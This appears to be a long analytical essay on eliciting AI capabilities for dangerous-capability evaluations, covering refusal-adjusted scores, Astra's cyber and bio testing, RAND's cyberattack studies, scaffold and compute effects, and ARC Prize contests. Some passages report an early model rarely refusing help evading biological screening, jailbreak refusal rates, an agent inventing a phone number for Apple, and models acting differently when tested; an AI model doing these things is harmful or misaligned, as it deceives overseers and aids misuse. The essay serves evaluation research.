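The adjustment changes the result of the tacit knowledge test. Of its 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and avoided 16. Counting those 16 as correct gives 54, or 90%. SecureBio's method leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the threshold, while the raw score is well below it. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for refusals. Better prompts or tools might still have helped Astra with the questions it tried and got wrong.

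For the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. When predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses could enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. The helpful-only version did slightly worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Refusals therefore probably didn't lower the ordinary version's scores much on these tests, though the scores do not show what a specialist team could have achieved with the same model.

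OpenAI made the greatest effort in cybersecurity. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, standard research tools, web access, and up to 64 additional agents to share the work. Astra's first browser exploit worked only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, but 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also broke into the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI did not let the experts offer ideas, because it wanted to know what Astra could do on its own. A skilled attacker working with the model might have got further.

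The company's own test revealed a more dangerous ability than Irregular's outside test did. In Irregular's test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two tests may have used different targets, and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet.

In-house tests can also overstate capabilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but exploited a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the score. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

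Despite this detail, outsiders cannot judge how thorough most of the work was. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", which could mean a few alternative prompts or months of engineering. For most tests, the card does not show how scores changed as OpenAI put in more effort.

The companies do have one advantage over ordinary contest entrants, which is access to model versions that the public never gets. Anthropic released one of its 2026 models in two forms. It offers Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and it offers Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. A contest that used Fable 5 would be weak evidence of what the underlying model could do in those fields. A company can also share this access with outsiders, as OpenAI did when it gave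 SecureBio an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards.

### After a company concedes the danger

In 2025, AI companies began to move beyond arguing that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards now kept the risk acceptable.

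In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It released Astra on 3 September because it judged that these protections reduced the risk enough.

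Slightly underestimating a capability does less harm once a company has acknowledged that its model has the capability and added safeguards. But for thresholds they say their models have not reached, companies still rely on the argument that the models lack the capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level in biology because it missed the thresholds on four tests, and that it was below the High level in speeding up AI research. Either conclusion could be wrong if the testing failed to elicit the model's full capabilities.

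Evaluating safeguards also requires an upper bound on how much a determined attacker could get past them. In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI has other protections, such as software that monitors conversations, which may stop an attacker who gets past the model's refusals. But the refusal test has the same weakness as a capability test, because better attackers may succeed where OpenAI's failed.

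Outside testers can also help. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the monitoring software switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. If someone stole a model's weights, the company's monitoring would no longer protect anyone, so the unprotected model's capability would matter again.

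### RAND's two studies

Two studies by the research organisation RAND show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

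On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical backgrounds, but the effects were generally too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused requests from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

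Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes. In at least one case, however, an agent built on progress left by a different model, so not every success was independent.

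The models in the later study were newer and could run commands themselves instead of advising a person, and the attacks no longer depended on that person's skill or patience. Comparing the studies cannot separate the effects of these changes. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would show how much the agent contributed, and a new trial of people using the 2026 models as chatbots would show how much the newer models contributed.

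There is indirect evidence that better elicitation accounts for some of the change. Palisade's Claude Code agent had solved almost every challenge at AI vs. Humans six months before RAND's trial began. Those challenges were different from RAND's, but the result suggests that a trial of people using chatbots missed much of what AI could already do in security.

Other evidence points to better models as the explanation. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code had helped Opus 4.5 but not the older Opus 4.1. RAND's trial included Opus 4.1, so an agent built on the trial's models might have gained less. Anthropic has also found that newer models need less help. Its earlier models struggled to play a Pokémon game even with a scaffold that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 completed the game with a minimal, vision-only scaffold.

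Results from the UK institute come closer to a controlled comparison of models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models, with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12 runs, with the other cut short by an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

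Both causes probably contributed to RAND's result, and they likely reinforce each other, because being able to run commands helps a model most when it can recover from its mistakes. METR's experiments measure the scaffold's contribution better because they change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed.

### Academic studies have the same problem

Under-elicitation also occurs outside companies. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

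The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. These figures depend on estimated testing dates, because most papers did not say when they ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had a score on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may have been more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature is uncertain.

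Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21% said whether reasoning was switched on. In the rest, a reader could not tell whether a failure was due to the model or the setting. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. A doctor or policymaker who read only the abstract might conclude that AI could not do a task when the study had shown only that an old model failed at it without tools.

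Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions a better model or scaffold would overturn. RAND did repeat its own, publishing on 28 May 2026 the trial that found little benefit from AI and, four weeks later, the study in which agents solved every challenge.

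## How much difference do the scaffold and the computing budget make?

How much of a model's hidden ability a crowd of competitors can bring out depends on how much their scaffolds and computing budgets matter. Researchers who ran the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks found differences ranging from undetectable to nearly 50 points.

### Large effects

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require them to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each, after publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, carries out the plan with tools, and checks the answer, which it can send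 back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan and then follows it.

The table gives success rates on the harder of the two levels Starace tested, excluding runs that ended because of a particular software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
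| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus, may be too high. The software fault affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the two more elaborate scaffolds. It ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The true gap depends on how Opus would have done in those runs, and is probably between 14 and 28 points.

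ReAct also had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. Tools are part of a scaffold, so a gap caused by tools is still a scaffold effect, but giving ReAct a search tool might have removed much of it. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their scores differed by only 1 to 11 points for four of the models and by 26 points for Haiku, the weakest. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, contrary to the original plan. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help more when the model can't reason at length before acting.

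On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for stronger models. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed results for 18 models on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, and found that adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding that of the model. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so such a change would be equivalent to two years of progress.

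Most of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons set one general-purpose scaffold against one designed for the benchmark. They acknowledge that the results therefore depend heavily on that general-purpose scaffold, which makes a model write Python code for every action, even a web search. They also warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, in which case they would lose some of their advantage on new tasks.

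### Small effects

METR compared its own simple scaffolds with the commercial ones that many programmers use. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. In Triframe, a METR scaffold, copies of the model propose several actions and vote on them. METR repeatedly resampled its data to see how much the results might vary by chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

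The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage. They are mostly meant for people who check in on the work, and at the end of many runs GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user. METR also tested the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version adapted to Codex, though it doubted that the adapted version would have more than doubled the time horizon. To check whether Claude Code needed more computing, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), but the time horizon barely changed.

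*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. But the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total averages fewer than 800 tokens per turn with either model, which seems too few for an agent that has to reread its instructions and earlier work every turn.

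The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands sometimes submitted plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. On the eight tasks that involved writing a new program, OpenHands succeeded 69% of the time and the other two 38%. With only 16 attempts per scaffold, this is weak evidence that similar averages can hide larger differences between kinds of task.

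These studies don't show how much a score would change if the same agent ran again. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and then repeating many of the runs unchanged. The main tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, and the agents had no internet access.

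No scaffold was best overall. On the 45 hardest repairs, each scaffold came first with some models, and the scaffolds' averages across models were within 2 points of one another. Four of the models also attempted the easier repairs, 445 of which could be scored. On those, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, although one is much more complex than the other. In eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds running the same model, the results ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points.

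There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had been cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. A competition could reveal such favourable pairings, but a team could not predict them from results with another model.

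Liu and Han's results also weaken one argument for inviting many teams. On CORE-Bench, different scaffolds had solved different tasks, which suggested that a more varied set of entrants would solve more of them. On the hardest software repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, but so did running the same scaffold again. The tasks that only a given scaffold solved in the first run were also different from those that only it solved in the next. On tasks like these, an organiser might learn as much from running one good agent several times as from adding more entrants.

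### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with a scaffold built for software repair and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's score fell by almost 48 points. Liu and Han used the full benchmark and mostly found gaps of under 5 points, though with newer models. Their minimal scaffold did well, so simplicity cannot explain the general-purpose scaffold's poor results, and that scaffold was probably just poorly suited to software repair.

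A faulty connection between scaffold and benchmark can have an even larger effect. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.4 points for the choice of model. But it also points out that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so part of the apparent effect of scaffolds came from the quality of the connecting software. By contrast, on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark the paper cites, five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points with the same scaffold.

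The scaffold's effect probably also depends on the type of task. An agent that repairs software can do nearly everything from a command line, so extra tools add little. GAIA's questions also require finding information online, and a poor search tool can make a question unanswerable. Other kinds of work can be just as sensitive to the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The same model's score varied by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' ranking changed with the scaffold. There is still little evidence outside programming, and the GAIA comparison did not separate the effect of the tools from that of the loop.

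Some models may also do best in their own developers' scaffolds, as commercial models did in an earlier study that *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which outsiders could not easily copy. Opus 4.5's result with Claude Code on CORE-Bench fits this idea, but METR's test of the same pairing does not. In Liu and Han's study, Opus 5.5 solved about 2 points more of the easier tasks with Claude Code than with the other scaffolds, and slightly fewer of the hardest ones. The effect can be much larger for models trained further on records from one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold.

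Finally, many of the studies are too small to settle the question. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Vats and Golev had 50 tasks and one attempt at each, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Small samples can also show an effect where there is none. In an earlier study that Liu and Han cite, ten repeated runs of an unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. Chance alone will usually produce a gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds, since that gap can never be negative, and headlines tend to quote the largest gaps.

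For a competition, the relevant comparison is between the best entry and the scaffold that a company's own testers would otherwise have used, not the worst scaffold in a study. If the testers already have a mature scaffold and the tasks are ordinary programming, these results suggest that a crowd's scaffolds would usually add a few points, and occasionally more for a particular model. If their scaffold lacks a tool that the tasks require, the gain could be tens of points, though one competent outsider might achieve most of it. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that the best and worst scaffolds differ on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also warns that adjusting the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

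### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models keep the same order when a change of scaffold changes their scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that the order mostly held on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but changed substantially on most benchmarks. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench, the order tended to reverse.

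*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a smaller set of tasks can rank agents in the same order as the full benchmark. Ndzomga chooses the tasks using results from some scaffolds, then compares how agents with a new scaffold rank on those tasks and on the full benchmark. The paper reports that rankings are stable even when the scaffold changes, with about 90% of pairs of agents keeping their order under the best method of choosing tasks. Because the agents keep the same scaffold in both rankings, the result doesn't show that the best model in one scaffold would be best in another, though it is useful for making leaderboards cheaper.

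The studies are therefore compatible, and Gundlach and colleagues address the question that matters for comparing models. Starace's results agree with theirs. In the table above, a different model comes first with each scaffold: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Opus loses its first place if the runs with the software fault count as failures. Haiku comes last in every column. Similarly, on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last with all three scaffolds, while models in between changed places. Large differences between models seem to persist when the scaffold changes, but small ones often do not.

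A scaffold can also make models look equal by doing their work for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and another leading model both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no AI model scored 96.8. The grader checked the form of the answer more than its content, which helped hide the problem. When the researchers left decisions about retries, duplicates and submission to the models and graded the content of the records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

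### What more computing adds

Entrants can also let an agent work longer or try more often. AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far more tokens than tests usually allow. They used one simple ReAct-style scaffold, which summarised older parts of the work when the record grew too long. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs it was told whether each answer was correct, or how good it was, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

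The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in the benchmark's own points. "Larger budget" means raising the budget from the top of the usual range to this study's limit. "Repeated submission" compares the first answer with the best result after further answers. "Ten separate runs" divides the full budget among ten attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and compares the result with one long attempt. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added.

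| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Larger budget | Repeated submission | Ten separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
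| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

A larger budget helped most in mathematics and on expert questions. The mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On the two software benchmarks, the usual limits were already generous and raising them added little, which agrees with METR's experience with Claude Code. A small usual budget does not always limit performance, since allowing hundreds of times as many tokens on HealthBench made almost no difference.

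Repeated submission helped on every benchmark, but people can't always use the gain. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the agent was told whether its answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets this feedback automatically, while someone following a model's advice on a long laboratory procedure may not.

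In cybersecurity, models showed no clear performance limit even with very large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 CTF challenges and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low level and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one. However, the researchers counted any gain equivalent to at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so progress could be very slow.

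Newer models usually did better with large budgets. They solved more tasks, including some that older models could not, and were more reliable, but they did not always use fewer tokens. A token limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore understate this year's model's abilities more. Dividing the budget among many attempts helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

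A score at one budget is therefore enough only when more spending would hardly change it. In a review of ways to measure agents' abilities, METR recommends accounting for the returns to spending when scores keep rising. It adds that agents should ideally know their budget in advance, because someone with a week would choose a different strategy from someone with a day. If all entrants have the same amount to spend, one with a cheap scaffold can make more attempts, so an expensive scaffold is worth using only if it improves the score by more than those extra attempts would.

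McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they deliberately kept the method simple. They used the same scaffold for every benchmark and did not try more elaborate strategies, such as exploring several approaches and moving effort to the most promising. Where more tokens stopped helping, the scaffold may have been the cause. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended with part of the budget unused because the agent kept giving essentially the same answer.

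## Does the winning score set an upper limit on what the model can do?

When an agent genuinely solves a task, this shows that its model can solve it with the same scaffold and budget. A failure shows much less, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or another attempt might have succeeded. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing two settings tripled one model's score on a set of puzzle games. The best honest score in a competition is therefore a lower bound on the most the model can do, but an argument that the model can't do something needs an upper bound.

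The winning score is a lower bound on what the model can do, but only for people with at least the winner's budget and access. The score may also be partly due to luck, which an organiser can check by running the winning agent again.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an agent that they were testing it, even though a model that recognises a test may behave differently. They did so because a success would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent knew about the test. A failure would have been harder to interpret. They also told the agent which kinds of human help would not count against it, since it might otherwise have avoided asking and done worse than it could.

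### What an upper bound requires

The winning score can support an upper limit only if more teams, time or money would have added little. Suppose the winner solved 60% of the tasks, and there is good reason to believe that further effort could add at most five points. The upper limit is then 65%. Organisers need separate evidence for the five-point margin, because the winning score doesn't show what other people might achieve with the same model.

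The most direct evidence that the winning score is an upper limit would be a flat curve of best score against effort. To draw one for the number of teams, an organiser can take many random groups of 10, 20 and 40 teams, find the best score in each group, and average the results for each size. If groups of 40 do no better than groups of 20, another 40 similar teams would probably add little. The organiser also needs curves for developers' hours and for tokens, because scores can level off as teams are added but still rise with more hours or tokens. A thousand teams under a tight token limit may all stall at the same score, then all improve once the organiser raises the limit. In AISI's security tests, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens, so a contest with a much lower limit could easily have produced a false plateau.

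Agreement between teams would also help, particularly if they failed on the same tasks and not just the same number of tasks. The teams would need to have developed their methods independently. If ten entrants copied the same public scaffold, their agreement would probably reflect mostly that scaffold's weaknesses.

Organisers can also raise the prize and see whether the best score improves. If it doesn't, prize money may already have attracted all the useful effort it can. This is weaker evidence, because the larger prize may still be too small for the teams that stayed away, or may come too late for them to build anything.

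Several common features of contests can keep the winning score below what the model can do, even when the curves are flat. At BSidesSF in 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, so more teams could not have raised the best score, but harder challenges might have revealed greater ability. A curve based on the teams that entered also cannot show how absent specialists, such as the start-ups that declined Palisade's invitation, would have done. Limits on computing and bans on particular models hold scores down for everyone. Even a carefully established upper limit for one model does not apply to its successor.

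For claims about misuse, the organiser only has to show that likely attackers would not score much higher than the winner, but those attackers do not have to follow the contest's rules.

### ARC Prize 2025

ARC Prize 2025 shows how much those rules can matter. The contest used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same rule to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle, so impossible tasks cannot explain a low score.

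The contest ran on Kaggle for just over seven months and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at a reported $0.20 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, also keeps an open leaderboard without the contest's restrictions, where a company called Poetiq scored 54% at about $30 per task with a scaffold built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

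| System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 45% | $77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | Semi-private | 54% | about $30 |

The contest and the leaderboard used different test sets of 120 tasks each. The foundation kept the contest's final set fully private, but it had tested commercial models on the leaderboard's semi-private set through their companies' servers, so some of those tasks may have leaked. eWeek reports that the organisers calibrated the sets to make scores comparable, so a difference in difficulty probably explains little of the 30-point gap. Leaks might explain some of it, although they could also have raised the 31% that Gemini 3 Pro scored without Poetiq's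 help.

Entrants' programs had no internet access during scoring, so, as ARC Prize notes, they could not use models such as GPT, o3 and Claude, which run on their companies' servers. NVARC instead trained a small model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), according to NVIDIA, where the team's members work. The winning score of 24% is therefore not an upper limit for any leading commercial model.

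The rules also restricted costs, though accounts of the limit differ. eWeek reports $0.42 per task, while ARC Prize's rules list about $2.50 as a condition for the grand prize. Both figures are less than a tenth of what Poetiq spent.

Poetiq's result is more useful for measuring elicitation, since it compares the same model with and without a scaffold. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* describes the scaffold as a loop in which the model proposes a solution, gets feedback, and revises until the system judges the result good enough. The scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at nearly 40 times the cost. More spending cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length, cost more than twice as much as Poetiq's system and scored nine points lower.

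Poetiq says its scaffold brought Opus 4.5 to a similar score, at about $60 per task. Opus had done better than Gemini 3 Pro without the scaffold, so their similar scores with it are a little surprising. Perhaps the scaffold limited both scores, in which case 54% was not the most either model could achieve.

Poetiq announced its result 17 days after the contest closed, having fitted Gemini 3 into its existing system within hours of the model's release. With a newer model and more money per task, it more than doubled the best score from a very large crowd of contestants. This is a problem for anyone who relies on crowds to find a model's upper limit, because the contestants were looking for the best performance within the contest's rules, which excluded Poetiq's approach.

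### Had the contest reached a plateau?

The 1,455 teams probably did not reach even the highest score possible within the rules. The five prize-winning scores were 24.0%, 16.5%, 12.6%, 6.7% and 6.5%. If these were the five highest, they allow a rough estimate of how the best score depended on the number of teams.

Suppose only half the teams had entered, chosen at random. NVARC would have been among them with probability 1/2. The best team present would have been the runner-up with probability 1/4, the third-placed team with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected best score is then:

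**24.0/2 + 16.5/4 + 12.6/8 + 6.7/16 + 6.5/32 + … ≈ 18.5%**

The same calculation for a quarter of the teams gives about 13%. So each of the last two doublings of the number of teams added roughly five points, with no sign of a plateau. The estimate depends heavily on NVARC's lead, some of which could be luck. It also treats the teams as independent, although NVARC built on the 2024 winners' method and might have done worse without it.

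The teams' scores had not converged either. NVARC beat the runner-up by 7.5 points, and only three teams reached 10%. The top three all used similar methods, in which a model trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering. Even if they had scored the same, that might have shown only how far this approach could go.

In December 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the next contest had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system worked offline on hidden tasks. An estimate of 24% as the limit for cheap offline systems would therefore have been 67 points too low within 13 months.

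Part of this gain must have come from a year of new models and methods, and the limits on computing may have changed too. The foundation wrote in 2025 that reaching a high score was now mostly a matter of engineering, while reaching it cheaply still needed new ideas. The 2026 teams may have had those ideas, or the old methods may have been capable of more than the organisers thought. All the winning code is open source, so researchers could test this by running it with only the models available in 2025. A high score would show that the earlier teams had fallen well short of what those models could do. A low score would be less conclusive, since the new code may suit only newer models.

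Prize money is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. First prize was $25,000 in 2025, and an early version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page offered up to $425,000 for 2026. That 17-fold increase doesn't necessarily explain the 67-point gain, because the 2025 contest already had a $700,000 grand prize for any team that reached 85%. No team came close that year, but that did not mean a solution was far off.

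### Best-case and average performance

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are badly suited to finding the most that agents can do. A benchmark averages results over many tasks, which keeps the budget for each task low. It also counts an attempt as a failure when an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a server fault, stops the agent. They recommend "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and a generous budget, help it past incidental obstacles, and read its logs closely. Even a single success can give policymakers an early warning, because what an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common.

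In "upper-bound elicitation", the tester tries to get the agent's best possible performance, but the result is still only a lower bound on what the agent can do at most.

In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's policies or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it had already received. An automatic benchmark could have recorded any of these five problems as a failure.

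A normal budget could also have hidden the result, because a tester who stopped the agent at $100 would have seen an unfinished task. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but the whole trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The trial supports only the narrow claim that an agent can get a simple app published with very little help. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing, so the trial is poor evidence that agents can build good apps.

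A single success may be luck. Kapoor and colleagues accept that it shows a task is feasible but not what to expect from a typical attempt. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%. The researchers also did two practice runs, but these stopped before submission, so they do not count as further successes.

A low success rate can be enough for someone who can keep trying. If an agent breaks into a system once in 50 attempts on average, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting in. If the first failure raises an alarm, the chance stays at 2%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the best result together with the success rate per dollar, or the share of tasks an agent solves when it has many attempts.

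Failures are even harder to learn from. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures, and even then the limit would apply only to that scaffold and budget.

Competitions have an advantage over isolated demonstrations because organisers can record every entry, while a published success may be the only one among many unreported attempts. These records make it possible to estimate how rare success was, provided entrants also disclose the private runs they made before submitting.

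### Three different scores from one contest

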